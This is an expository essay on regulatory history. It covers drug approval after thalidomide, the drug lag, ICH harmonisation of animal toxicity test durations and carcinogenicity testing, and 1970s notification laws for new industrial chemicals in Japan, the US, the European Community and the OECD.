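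Treaties are also slow, and how much a country loses by waiting for one depends on *b*. Suppose the payoffs in the two-country game are yearly amounts over ten years, and a treaty would take five years to come into force. With *b* at 2, a country loses 30 if it acts alone and is never followed, but gains 15 if it waits for the treaty. With *b* at 4, it gains 35 by waiting, but 62 by acting alone if the other country follows after one year. Acting alone remains better unless the other country takes more than about four years and four months to follow. With *b* at 6, the country gains from testing even in years when it tests alone, so waiting for the treaty only reduces its total payoff.

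A government can also combine the two by acting first and letting its law lapse after a year unless the other country has adopted it too. With *b* at 2, the other country's best reply is to free ride for that year and then adopt the rule, which gives it 31 over the ten years instead of 4. The leader loses 3 in the first year but ends with 24, more than it would have gained from the treaty. For this to work, the law must also lapse if the other country later drops its own.

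The threat to let the law lapse is credible here because testing alone leaves the leader worse off by 3 a year. If the leader would gain by testing alone, the other country would have no reason to believe the threat. In the ordinary case with *b* at 6, the lack of a credible threat doesn't matter, because the other country tests anyway. But when *g* is also 6, each government waits for the other to go first. The other country can then ignore the deadline, because it knows the leader would rather test alone than not test at all.

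## Drug approval after thalidomide

Since 1938, the United States has required evidence that a new drug is safe before it goes on sale, and since 1962, evidence that it works. Neither law set a minimum testing period, but both kept drugs off the market until they had been tested. After 1962, testing took so long that American patients often got new drugs years later than British patients. Other governments began to demand similar evidence during the 1960s, but they were also reacting to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, so it isn't obvious that they were following the United States.

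### The sixty-day clock

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed about a hundred people. The act required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA as a medical reviewer in 1960, writes in *Autobiographical Reflections* that a company could start selling if officials hadn't objected within sixty days. Somebody reminded the reviewers on the fifty-ninth day, and Kelsey had heard of one drug that reached the market because they forgot.

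Officials could extend the sixty-day deadline to 180 days after filing, or declare an application incomplete if they listed what was missing. The company then had to supply it, and the review period started again. John Swann, an FDA historian, says in the radio station WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that this happened several times with thalidomide.

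The German company Chemie Grünenthal had sold thalidomide since 1957, and in September 1960 its American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the file because they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill, but all three FDA reviewers found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and noticed mistakes in the translated studies. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, suggested that the drug might seem harmless in animals because they absorbed so little of it. Kelsey found that most of the doctors' reports, of which there were about thirty, were testimonials rather than studies. Warsh (2018) points out that the popular story of a woman alone against a powerful company leaves out her colleagues, although Kelsey recalled that the three "were not much of a team" and worked in separate divisions.

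Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time and developed painful tingling in their arms and feet. She asked Richardson-Merrell for more evidence that the drug was safe, and later that it was safe in pregnancy, since a drug that damaged an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus. The company had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It offered to print a warning on the label and pressed for approval before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. In November 1961 Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany, where doctors had connected it with birth defects. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its American application the following March.

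Thalidomide deformed an estimated 10,000 children or more, according to *Thalidomide and its sequelae* (Breckenridge et al., 2012). The FDA traced ten American cases to pills that doctors had received for clinical trials, and at least seven to pills from abroad.

The evidence of danger came from patients in Germany, not from American tests, while the application was stuck in Washington. Americans therefore benefited from waiting while others used the drug. Kelsey writes that her objections were largely theoretical, because nobody had shown that the drug was safe. She suspected that Richardson-Merrell had prepared its case carelessly because the drug was already selling well in Europe. The United States was also lucky, because a company with better studies might have won approval within sixty days, long before anyone suspected birth defects.

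### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. A proposal to require companies to prove that their drugs worked made little progress until the thalidomide story broke. According to the FDA, both houses of Congress then passed it unanimously in October 1962.

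In the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the US Congress required "substantial evidence" of efficacy, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. It also ended the automatic approval of drugs when officials failed to act in time. Officials now had 180 days, up from 60, to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing, and the two sides could agree on a longer period. If officials missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market, which made the new deadline much easier to ignore.

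Congress also tightened the rules on testing drugs in people. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'* notes that the 1938 law had contained very little about such testing. Companies now had to submit animal results first, and doctors had to obtain their patients' consent in most cases. These provisions dealt most directly with thalidomide, because Richardson-Merrell had sent it to more than a thousand doctors and told some of them not to worry much about keeping records. Requiring proof of efficacy wouldn't have kept thalidomide out, because it worked as a sedative, and the FDA had already stopped it under the old law. Kefauver wanted the efficacy requirement for another reason, and the disaster gave him the votes to pass it.

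The amendments didn't specify how long a trial should last. A company had to test until it satisfied the FDA, which came to expect more testing. Kelsey remembers the thalidomide application as four volumes, each the size of a city telephone book, whereas later applications filled 150 or more. In the late 1950s the FDA took about seven months on average to review a new drug. By the early 1980s approval took more than three times as long as twenty years earlier.

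### Britain, Europe and Japan

When thalidomide went on sale in Britain, companies there didn't have to supply any evidence that a drug was safe. The government set up a working party on medicines in 1959, and after the disaster a committee under Lord Cohen recommended a quick, voluntary scheme. Ministers accepted this in April 1963, in a statement printed in Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament. A new Committee on Safety of Drugs would assess toxicity tests before a drug entered clinical trials, and the trial results before it went on general sale. Two members of Cohen's committee objected that a voluntary scheme wouldn't be enough, but ministers replied that action on safety shouldn't wait for a law, which would take time. The new committee began reviewing drugs at the beginning of 1964.

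Britain's voluntary scheme had no legal powers and didn't assess efficacy. A government reacting to thalidomide would naturally concentrate on safety, so the scheme looks more like a response to the disaster than a copy of the American law. The American example did help it to work, however. Breckenridge and colleagues report that British companies cooperated partly to avoid procedures as rigorous as the FDA's. As late as 1970, a writer in The Spectator praised the scheme for costing a fraction of what the "heavily bureaucratised" FDA did. The companies' motive was almost the reverse of the California effect, in which companies lobby for the stricter rule.

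In January 1965 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted a directive on medicines and gave its members until the end of 1966 to comply. They had to refuse to approve a drug that was harmful in normal use or whose maker hadn't sufficiently proved that it worked. Officials had 120 days to decide, plus another 90 in exceptional cases (European Communities, 1965).

The directive resembled the American law much more closely than the British scheme did. It combined prior approval, proof of efficacy and a deadline for officials, and it came little more than two years after the amendments. Thalidomide alone doesn't readily explain the efficacy requirement. But European officials could have reached it without American help, because it's hard to decide how much risk to accept from a drug without knowing its benefits. The directive also had its own purpose, which was to bring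 the members' laws closer together. American influence is likely, but establishing it would require drafts or minutes that refer to the American law.

Britain replaced its voluntary scheme with the Medicines Act of 1968, which covered efficacy as well as safety. Licensing took effect on 1 September 1971, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *Drugs Safety*, although Breckenridge and colleagues give 1972. In the House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1968), one speaker recalled that thalidomide had given the country "a severe jolt". Breckenridge and colleagues write that the British didn't want less protection than people had in the rest of Europe, even though the European directive didn't yet apply to them. Thalidomide therefore gave Britain a reason to legislate, and the European example influenced the law's contents. Any American influence on the efficacy requirement may have come through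 Europe.

In 1967 Japan's health ministry set out the evidence, including clinical trials, that a company needed to get a new drug approved. Thalidomide had stayed on sale in Japan until September 1962, and the state eventually recognised several hundred of its victims. By 1967 some victims' families were suing the government and the manufacturer. Officials had time to study foreign rules during the five-year delay, but pressure at home could also explain the new policy.

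The countries that thalidomide harmed most were not the first to act, which suggests that the disaster was not the only influence. West Germany, where Grünenthal was based, did not require full approval, with proof of efficacy, until a 1976 law, ten years after the European deadline. The United States, which had few victims, acted first because it already had a safety law, an agency to enforce it and an efficacy proposal before Congress. Governments were responding to the same disaster, but their speed depended on the laws, agencies and proposals they already had. The United States probably influenced other countries' demand for proof of efficacy more than their decision to regulate.

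### What the United States paid

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the 1962 amendments had cost American patients in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs made from a single chemical that nobody has sold before) a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

To estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that companies want a larger range of drugs when they expect a larger market. He estimated the expected market from the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors about two years earlier. In the data for 1948 to 1962, companies each year closed about two-thirds of the gap between the number of drugs they had and the number they wanted. Continuing this calculation after 1962 gave 41 new drugs a year, about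 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the amendments.

Peltzman then valued the missing drugs by how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for them than they cost. On this measure, one year's new drugs brought buyers $51.9 million a year before the amendments and $9.9 million a year afterwards. Because a drug goes on bringing benefits for years, he treated the $42 million difference as a permanent annual loss, worth $420 million at a discount rate of 10%. He estimated that American patients lost another $420 million with each further year's missing drugs.

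Peltzman weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. He reasoned that if companies had often fooled doctors before 1962, doctors would have learned better and abandoned many new drugs within four years. Demand hardly fell, so he estimated that patients wasted only $0.4 million on each year's new drugs in the first year after they came out. This put the net loss at between $330 million and about $400 million a year, depending on how long a drug's benefits last, which was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

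Peltzman's argument is weakest on the money wasted on ineffective drugs. Patients often recover whatever they take, so a doctor can go on prescribing a useless drug for years. After 1962 the FDA had to review the drugs already on the market, and it eventually judged about three in ten of some 3,400 products ineffective. Peltzman checked his results against the judgement of hospitals and expert panels and still concluded that the waste was trivial, but that's hard to believe.

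The fall in new drugs is better established than its cause. New drug introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model reproduces that drop, but it was fitted to only fifteen years of data and doesn't measure whether chemists were running out of promising discoveries. Breckenridge and colleagues maintain that innovation didn't suffer at all, calling the 1960s a golden era for drug research. But they don't count new drugs, and some of the decade's medicines must have come from research that began before 1962. Peltzman's paper also leaves out safety. This omission doesn't matter for thalidomide, which the old law had kept out, but the stricter rules on trials may have prevented other injuries.

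Comparing two countries avoids part of the difficulty, because a shortage of discoveries should affect both. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), William Wardell found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Peltzman used earlier figures of Wardell's to show that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many between 1966 and 1971.

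Peltzman thought even this comparison understated the effect. Most new drugs in Britain came from companies that also sold a good deal in America. If meeting the American rules made a drug unprofitable to develop, British patients never got it either. A strict rule in a large market can therefore reduce the supply of new drugs in countries that haven't adopted it.

Such counts give a trivial drug the same weight as an important one, but some of the missing drugs were important. Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* notes that the United States approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while they continued to appear in Britain. Econlib cites Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from more dangerous sleeping pills during the five years when nitrazepam was available in Britain but not in the United States. Richardson-Merrell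 had likewise promoted thalidomide as much safer in an overdose than barbiturates. Without further tests, an official couldn't have known which of these two apparently safer sleeping pills would deform children.

Britain also suffered more harm from the side effects of new drugs, as one would expect, since it sold more of them. The 1962 amendments can't be the only reason some countries got drugs late. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a review of the research, reports long delays in Sweden and Norway as well as the United States, and the shortest in Britain and West Germany.

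### A faster review under the same law

The gap with Britain, which became known as the drug lag, persisted after Britain began to require proof of efficacy. According to *The drug lag* (1989), Britain was first to introduce 114 new drugs between 1977 and 1987, and the United States was first to introduce 41. Britain's average lead on the drugs it introduced first was five years, compared with about two and a half for the United States. Most of the remaining lag was delay, since only 70 drugs were now available in Britain alone, against 54 in the United States alone.

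The wait for approval in the United States didn't delay new drugs elsewhere, because many American companies launched them abroad first. These companies couldn't export drugs that the FDA hadn't approved, so they built factories abroad to make them. The American rule therefore moved some manufacturing out of the United States, as well as delaying new drugs there.

Some of the delay could be avoided without a new law. After 1973, new managers in the FDA's division for heart and kidney drugs cleared a backlog of blood-pressure drugs. According to the Cato Institute article, this brought the choice of drugs in America closer to that in other countries. Britain relaxed its rules in the early 1980s. Hartley and Maynard (1982) surveyed the delays that the Medicines Act caused to clinical trials, but by the time their study appeared, a scheme of exemptions had substantially reduced those delays.

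In the late 1980s people with AIDS and their supporters campaigned for faster access to new drugs, which made the old complaint about the drug lag harder to dismiss. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which required companies to pay fees that the FDA would use to hire more reviewers. The FDA would aim by 1997 to review 90% of ordinary applications within twelve months and 90% of urgent ones within six. These were again targets for officials, not limits on testing. Also in 1992, the FDA began to approve some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, as long as the company continued testing them. Congress kept its 1962 requirement that companies prove their drugs work.

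The United States could keep a costly rule for thirty years partly because its market was so large. Few large drug companies could do without American sales, so they usually launched there late rather than not at all. Politics also helped, because the parents of a child harmed by an approved drug know whom to blame, while someone who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never have heard of it.

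American patients went on waiting longer for new drugs even after other countries adopted similar laws. Britain and the EEC came to require proof of efficacy too, but they could ask for less of it or examine it faster. A country that led with a minimum testing period would have the same problem if others followed with a shorter one. Governments didn't begin to agree on how long particular drug tests should last until the 1990s.

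## Twelve months or six: long-term toxicity tests

Until the late 1990s, a company that wanted to sell Americans a new drug for long-term use generally had to test it for twelve months in dogs or another non-rodent species. The EU and Japan accepted six months. Neither adopted the American figure, and in 1998 regulators from all three agreed on nine months. These rules are closer to a minimum testing period than the 1962 American drug law is, because they set the length of the test itself.

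A long animal test delays a drug by less than the test's full length, though, because companies can study the drug in people and animals at the same time. According to EUPATI, a European programme that teaches patients how companies develop drugs, two weeks of animal tests can support a two-week trial in people. Companies generally need the longest animal studies only for trials of more than six months, and for approval to sell a drug that patients will take for more than three months.

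### What a longer study can find

In a chronic toxicity study, researchers give animals repeated doses of a drug, usually for six months or more. They compare the animals' weight, blood and organs with those of animals that didn't get the drug. They want to know which organs the drug damages, at what dose, and whether the damage heals.

Regulators ask for tests in two species, a rodent such as a rat and a non-rodent such as a dog, minipig or monkey (NC3Rs, *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies*). A chemical that one species tolerates may poison another. *A Comparison of the Results of Studies on Pesticides* (Baetcke, Phang and Dellarco, 2005), written for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cites a German review of 216 pesticides. In that review, dogs were generally more sensitive to insecticides than rats and mice, while rats seemed more sensitive to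 herbicides.

A longer study can reveal damage that builds up slowly, or that starts early but affects too few animals to be noticed in a shorter study. Baetcke and colleagues mention studies with only four dogs of each sex at each dose. In an invented example, a dose harms one dog in ten within six months and one in four within twelve. The chance that all eight dogs escape harm is 0.9⁸, or 43%, at six months, and 0.75⁸, or 10%, at twelve. With sixteen dogs, the chance at six months falls to 19%. Using more animals can therefore partly make up for a shorter study, but not if the drug harms no animal until the eighth month.

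### Why companies ran both tests

Regulators and drug-industry associations from the EU, Japan and the United States formed the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990 to reduce the differences between their testing requirements. At its first conference, in 1991, they compared their rules on chronic toxicity. The background section of ICH's S4 guideline, *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998), records a scientific consensus on six months for rodents but "different approaches" for non-rodents. It mentions studies of six and twelve months without naming the country that wanted twelve. *Duration of Acute and Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (Spindler and Van Cauteren, 2013) reports that the FDA originally required at least twelve months, while the EU and Japan accepted six.

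Companies that sold in all three markets often ran both a six-month and a twelve-month study, which partly duplicated each other. The shorter study seems unnecessary, since a twelve-month study also covers the first six months, and researchers can kill and examine some of the animals at six months. They did so in ten of a set of thirty studies that FDA scientists reviewed.

ICH could have ended the duplication by persuading Europe and Japan to accept a twelve-month study wherever they asked for a six-month one. That would have spared animals without weakening the American rule. But companies would still have needed a twelve-month study to satisfy the FDA, so they also had a reason to want the American test shortened. Mutual acceptance of data, under which countries accept tests done properly elsewhere, wouldn't have helped them, because even a properly done six-month study was too short for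 the FDA.

Companies that sold in America had to run the twelve-month study anyway, so European and Japanese officials had little reason to require it. They could probably learn about late damage from the studies run for the FDA, while smaller companies that sold only at home avoided the expense. The American rule may therefore have changed how companies tested without changing any foreign law.

### What appeared after six months

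To shorten the test safely, regulators had to know how often the second six months revealed anything important. Baetcke and colleagues summarise three reviews from the early 1990s. Lumley and colleagues (1992) found new toxic effects after six months in 9 of 75 cases, but no case in which results from twelve months or longer had affected a drug's development for use in patients. In dogs, all significant effects appeared within six months in 55 of 56 cases. Parkinson and colleagues (1995) found that dog studies longer than six months showed additional effects for 13 of 117 drugs. Both teams thought six months was enough.

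Contrera and colleagues (1993), at the FDA, disagreed. They compared 27 pairs of six-month and one-year dog studies of the same drugs and found something new in 5 pairs. They also found something new in 3 of the 10 one-year studies where researchers had examined some dogs at six months. They recommended keeping the twelve-month requirement until more data became available.

The estimates therefore run from about 2% to 30% of drugs. Some of that range is due to chance, since one fewer finding among the ten studies would have lowered the 30% figure to 20%. The teams also asked different questions. Lumley and colleagues asked whether late results had changed a drug's development, whereas Contrera and colleagues looked for information that would matter to a regulator, including effects that had seemed insignificant at six months. A late finding that doesn't stop a drug may still justify a lower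 dose or a warning on the label.

ICH then arranged a joint review. The regulators in each region searched their own records and together picked sixteen cases to examine closely. In some, nothing new had appeared by twelve months. In others, the regulators couldn't agree whether the two studies were similar enough for the extra time to explain the difference. In several, new effects appeared between six and twelve months, and the regulators concluded that a nine-month study would, or could, have detected them.

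Baetcke and colleagues, summarising a later paper by the working group, give the number of cases as seventeen in one sentence and eighteen in another. They report that the regulators agreed in only three cases that nothing new had appeared after six months. The working group had chosen dog studies that seemed to show late effects, so the cases can't be used to estimate how many drugs cause such effects, though they can suggest when the damage becomes visible.

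Nine months is halfway between six and twelve, so it looks like a negotiated compromise. The regulators had a scientific argument for it, but the argument relied on their judgment of what a nine-month study would have shown, not on results from one. They also disagreed about whether the late effects mattered for patients. Regulators who thought they did could accept nine months because it would catch most of them, while the others could accept it for the sake of a single rule.

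A workshop speaker in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013) attributes ICH's success partly to its small number of members, their similar technical ability, and their commitment to carrying out their agreements. Even so, S4 took seven years from the first conference. ICH released a draft in July 1997 and approved the final version in September 1998. The European version took effect in May 1999, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999). The FDA published the American version that June.

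### The exceptions that survived

ICH recommends six-month tests for rodents and nine-month tests for non-rodents in its S4 guideline. The guideline isn't legally binding, and a company can argue for a different length. The EU still accepts six-month studies in non-rodents, as its directive on drug testing allowed, but doesn't ask for one if a company has already done a longer study.

The United States also kept some flexibility. Under FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing* (1999), six months may be enough for drugs taken briefly from time to time, such as those for migraine or herpes. Six months may also be enough for drugs against life-threatening diseases, such as cancer chemotherapy, if there is already substantial long-term evidence from patients.

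The FDA kept the option of a twelve-month test for the drugs whose long-term effects it knew least about. It suggests that twelve months may be more appropriate for a drug for long-term use that it would approve after short trials, based on an indirect sign of benefit such as a blood test. Its example is some AIDS treatments. It also suggests twelve months for the first drug to act on a new molecular target, because nobody has experience of what such drugs do over many years.

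| | Non-rodent study before S4 | Non-rodent study under S4 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 months | 9 months; 6 or 12 for some drugs |
| EU | 6 months | 9 months, but 6 still acceptable |
| Japan | 6 months | 9 months |

Japan doesn't have the EU's exception, so its standard appears to have risen. The EU's exception also survived a broader revision of the rules on animal studies. *Non-clinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials for Pharmaceuticals* (Sjöberg and Jones, 2013) describes how regulators reluctantly approved a general guideline in 1997 with the non-rodent question still open, and began revising it in 2006 to remove such differences. The version they signed in 2009 recommends nine months, with a footnote that keeps six months for the EU. A company that wants to sell everywhere still has to run the nine-month study, so European officials may often see three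 more months of data than their own rule requires.

### The charge that ICH lowered standards

The sociologists Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, accuse ICH of reducing standards in the name of harmonising them. Their evidence comes from different tests, in which researchers give rodents a drug for eighteen to twenty-four months to see whether it causes cancer. By the late 1970s North America, western Europe and Japan all had the same standards for these tests, which called for both rats and mice, so there was little left to harmonise.

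At ICH, the industry and European regulators proposed dropping the mouse test, arguing that tumours in mice had no bearing on human risk. The FDA objected that the chemicals most likely to endanger people are those that cause cancer in more than one species. Under a 1997 compromise, a company could replace the long mouse test with a six-month test in mice genetically altered to develop tumours sooner, as long as it still ran the long test in rats. Nobody had yet validated the new test for detecting carcinogens.

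Public Citizen's *HRG Comments on Draft Guideline On Testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (1996) had warned against letting companies drop the mouse test. The American consumer group counted 65 substances with clear evidence of cancer in mice and no comparable evidence in rats. It also pointed out that trade associations held three of the six seats at ICH. The count shows that a rat test alone can miss carcinogens, but not how often it does. The compromise kept a mouse test, though a much shorter one.

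The industry then paid for and ran the validation, and filled all nine seats on its steering committee. Of the 21 chemicals tested, fifteen didn't cause cancer in people and six did, so the validation was better suited to showing whether the test would wrongly condemn safe drugs than whether it would miss dangerous ones. Of 32 tests of the six human carcinogens in the altered mice, 17 correctly identified the carcinogen, nine missed it and six were unclear. A British expert committee concluded that none of the new tests could replace the long mouse test, but European and American regulators continued to accept them.

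The 53% success rate understates how well the new system worked, because companies also had to test the drug in rats. Abraham and Ballinger mention research by an American government institute in which the altered mice alone missed more carcinogens than the old pair of long tests, but did better when combined with a long rat test. Even so, companies could use a negative mouse result to cast doubt on tumours in rats. By the mid-2000s, the FDA had received results from the most popular version of the mouse test for 17 drugs. Sixteen were negative, although most of those 16 drugs had tested positive in long rat studies. European and American regulators responded by recommending groups of 25 mice of each sex at each dose instead of 15.

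Abraham and Ballinger, who drew on 53 interviews as well as documents, call this regulatory capture, in which an agency drifts towards the interests of the industry it supervises. Regulators and companies say instead that they learned together and corrected the test when problems appeared. The poor validation results were known years before the correction, which counts against their account. But capture doesn't explain everyone's views equally well. Joseph Contrera, whose team at the FDA had defended the twelve-month dog study, told Durso, in *FDA Considers Altering Preclinical Testing Guidelines*, that the new cancer guideline would encourage innovation. He may have thought the evidence for the dog study was better than the evidence for the long cancer test.

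The usual argument for harmonisation is that conflicting requirements waste time and animals without making anyone safer. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, add that these conflicts can lead to extra trials in people. The argument works well for S4, because companies were running studies of two lengths, but poorly for the change to cancer testing, because the three regions already required the same tests.

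The FDA has since gone further. In its current list of ways to reduce animal testing, *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, it allows companies to replace the long rat test with an assessment of the other evidence about a drug's cancer risk. A company that also uses the altered mice may not need any two-year animal test, which is where Abraham and Ballinger thought the industry was heading. This time, regulators took part in a forward-looking study, reported in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, of how well such assessments predict the results of rat tests. Nobody had done the equivalent for the altered mice before ICH approved them.

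### What the last three months were worth

S4 shortened the American requirement for most drugs, but the evidence that it reduced safety is weak. Later research suggests that most toxic effects appear in studies shorter than nine months. Savtschenko (2021), in *Preclinical toxicity profiles of authorised medicinal products*, examined 51 drug substances approved in the EU. For many of them, a large share of the damage to the main organs first appeared in studies of three months or less. Savtschenko concluded that one to three months is largely sufficient for most drugs, but supported the use of two species. Effects that appeared only in the longer studies were also an uncertain guide to side effects in people.

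Baetcke and colleagues compared thirteen-week dog studies with studies lasting a year or more for 77 pesticides. For 58 of them, the lowest harmful dose and the highest harmless one were about the same at both lengths. The longer study gave a lower figure for the other nineteen, but the EPA team attributed most of these differences to the choice of doses, small samples or flaws in the shorter studies. That left only three pesticides for which a year-long study seemed to matter. The team had to make many such judgements, and for 35 of the pesticides it had no separate thirteen-week study. It used early measurements from the longer study instead, and these mostly didn't include tissue examinations. In those cases, the team could have missed liver damage that showed up under a microscope but not in a blood test.

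Comparisons like these also leave out drugs that never reached a long study. *CSL-Tox*, an analysis of studies from 1999 to 2020, excludes drugs that companies abandoned early. This omission doesn't weaken the case for shorter tests, because a long study of those drugs would have come too late to influence the decision to abandon them.

The risk of missing a rare drug that does its damage late is harder to judge. If 2% of drugs caused serious harm that only a twelve-month study could detect, a regulator that approved thirty long-term drugs a year would expect to miss one about every twenty months. These studies are each too small, and their definitions of serious harm too different, to rule out that rate. The FDA can ask for twelve months when a drug is the first of its kind, which reduces the risk and costs less than testing every drug for a year.

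Regulators could compare six-month tests with twelve-month ones largely because the United States had insisted on the longer test. A company that stops at nine months collects no data on effects that would have appeared in the next three, so regulators now have fewer chances to find out whether the nine-month compromise was right.

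## Advance notice and testing of new industrial chemicals

In the 1970s Japan, the United States and the European Community each passed a law on new industrial chemicals, such as dyes and solvents. The laws differed on whether companies had to test these chemicals at all, whereas the drug regulators in the same places disagreed about how long to test. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 24 mostly rich member countries, tried to reconcile the chemical laws. Its members bound themselves to accept each other's test data but only recommended a common set of tests.

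### Three laws, three waits

In 1968 people in western Japan fell ill after eating rice-bran oil contaminated with polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals. PCBs hardly break down in nature, and they become more concentrated at each step up the food chain. Japan passed its Chemical Substances Control Law in October 1973. According to the Ministry of the Environment's *Outline of the Chemical Substances Control Law*, officials examine each new chemical before anyone makes or imports it. They check for the properties that made PCBs dangerous: persistence, accumulation in living things and harm from long exposure.

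The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Principles of Hazard Identification* (2011) describes how the tests worked in the 1990s. A laboratory first tested for about two weeks whether microbes in sludge broke the chemical down. If they did so readily, officials considered it safe and testing stopped. Otherwise, the laboratory exposed carp to it for about eight weeks. If the chemical built up strongly in the fish, the company had to supply full toxicity data; if not, it could do shorter tests, including a 28-day study in rats. Each test therefore had its own minimum length, but a company could skip most of them if its chemical broke down easily.

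By the end of 1996, companies had submitted about 2,335 new chemicals. Officials marked 221 for monitoring and put none in the two most restricted classes. Before applying, companies may have dropped any chemical that resembled PCBs, so these numbers can't measure how much harm the law prevented.

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. It had to submit any safety data it already had, but didn't have to generate new data. According to the environmental group EDF, the company could start manufacturing if the EPA did nothing in that time. The 90 days were a period for agency review, like the 60 days in the 1938 drug law.

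The EPA could order tests only if it lacked the information to judge the risk, and if the chemical either might be dangerous or would be made in large quantities. Von Marschall (1982), in *OECD Efforts to Harmonize New Chemicals Testing*, points out that officials often needed test results to justify ordering tests. An official of the chemical manufacturers' association told him that the EPA had formally ordered tests for nine of the first 1,650 chemicals. Companies had tested about 80 more after informal negotiations, bringing the total to just over 5%.

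The European Community required only 45 days' notice before sale, but the notice had to include test results. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 79/831/EEC* (1979), companies had to supply a "base set" of data on the chemical's physical properties, short-term toxicity, potential to damage genes and effects on wildlife. A company could leave out a test if it explained why the test was impossible or unnecessary. Once the company's sales of the chemical reached 10 tonnes a year, or 50 tonnes in total, officials could ask for more tests, such as a fertility study. If earlier results were worrying, they could ask for a toxicity study lasting from 90 days to two years, so the longest tests took place after the chemical was already on sale.

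| Law | When the company gives notice | Tests it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1973 | Before manufacture or import; officials have three months to decide | Tests in steps, depending on earlier results |
| United States, 1976 | 90 days before manufacture or import | None, only data it already has |
| European Community, 1979 | 45 days before sale or import | A base set, and more as sales grow |

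Japan's three-month limit appears in its *Act on the Evaluation of Chemical Substances and Regulation of Their Manufacture* (1973), as amended to 2005. If officials don't know enough to classify a chemical, they must use test results to decide, which they can ask the company to provide.

Suppose a company gives notice of a new dye on 1 March. In the United States it can start making the dye on 30 May without testing it. In Europe it can start selling the dye on 15 April, but it must have finished the base set of tests before 1 March. The repeated-dose study in the base set takes about four weeks. Running that study and then waiting 45 days would take about 73 days, plus the time needed to prepare and write up the study.

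The longer American wait gave officials more time to review a new chemical, but they often had little information to review. In 2005 GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that companies generally didn't test new chemicals voluntarily. The EPA instead predicted their toxicity with models that compared them with similar molecules. But the American notice came before manufacture rather than before sale, so officials could act before factory workers handled the chemical.

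### The trade dispute

The European directive treated importing a chemical as putting it on the market, so imported chemicals needed the base set of tests before they could be sold. American exporters therefore had to pay for testing that European exporters did not need to sell in the United States. Von Marschall cites OECD estimates that a similar set of tests would cost $32,000 to $61,000, while the industry estimated $50,000 to $100,000. Half the chemicals on the American market in 1980 had sales of $50,000 a year or less, so testing could cost more than a year's sales, although Europe exempted most chemicals sold in quantities under a tonne a year.

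Companies could also have to repeat a test, because one country might reject results from a laboratory that had followed another country's instructions on doses or record-keeping. Exporters had little recourse under the trade rules of the time, which allowed health and environmental requirements unless a country used them to discriminate.

In 1981 the OECD dealt with the repeated tests through a decision on mutual acceptance of data. The OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* requires members to accept data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. It also recommends that members use these methods in their own testing. Each country could still decide which tests to ask for and whether the results were good enough to allow a chemical on sale.

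### How the minimum set became a recommendation

The OECD also drafted a decision that would have required every member to assess new chemicals before sale, using a minimum set of data. Von Marschall writes that the United States had started the OECD's work on harmonising chemical rules. In the last days of the Carter administration, the EPA proposed a testing policy based on the OECD's minimum data set. But the draft decision closely resembled the European directive, so the Europeans would have had to change little. Congress would have had to amend the 1976 act, which didn't let the EPA require tests of a group of chemicals merely because they were new. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, didn't want to amend it.

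The minimum set would also have cost more under the American system. Only 25–30% of the chemicals that companies notified the EPA about reached the market. At $50,000 a set, testing every notified chemical before manufacture would have cost roughly $170,000 to $200,000 for each one that went on sale. The United States could have reduced the cost by requiring tests only before sale, but the EPA would then have had no data on chemicals that workers were already making.

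OECD decisions don't bind members that abstain, so the United States could have abstained. But that risked isolating it, and it proposed weaker wording instead. Under a proposal that circulated in June 1982, members would agree that "sufficient information" should be available, and the minimum set would be only a recommendation. Robert Hormats, a State Department official, had reportedly said the year before that it would be hypocritical for the United States to accept in a recommendation what it would refuse in a decision.

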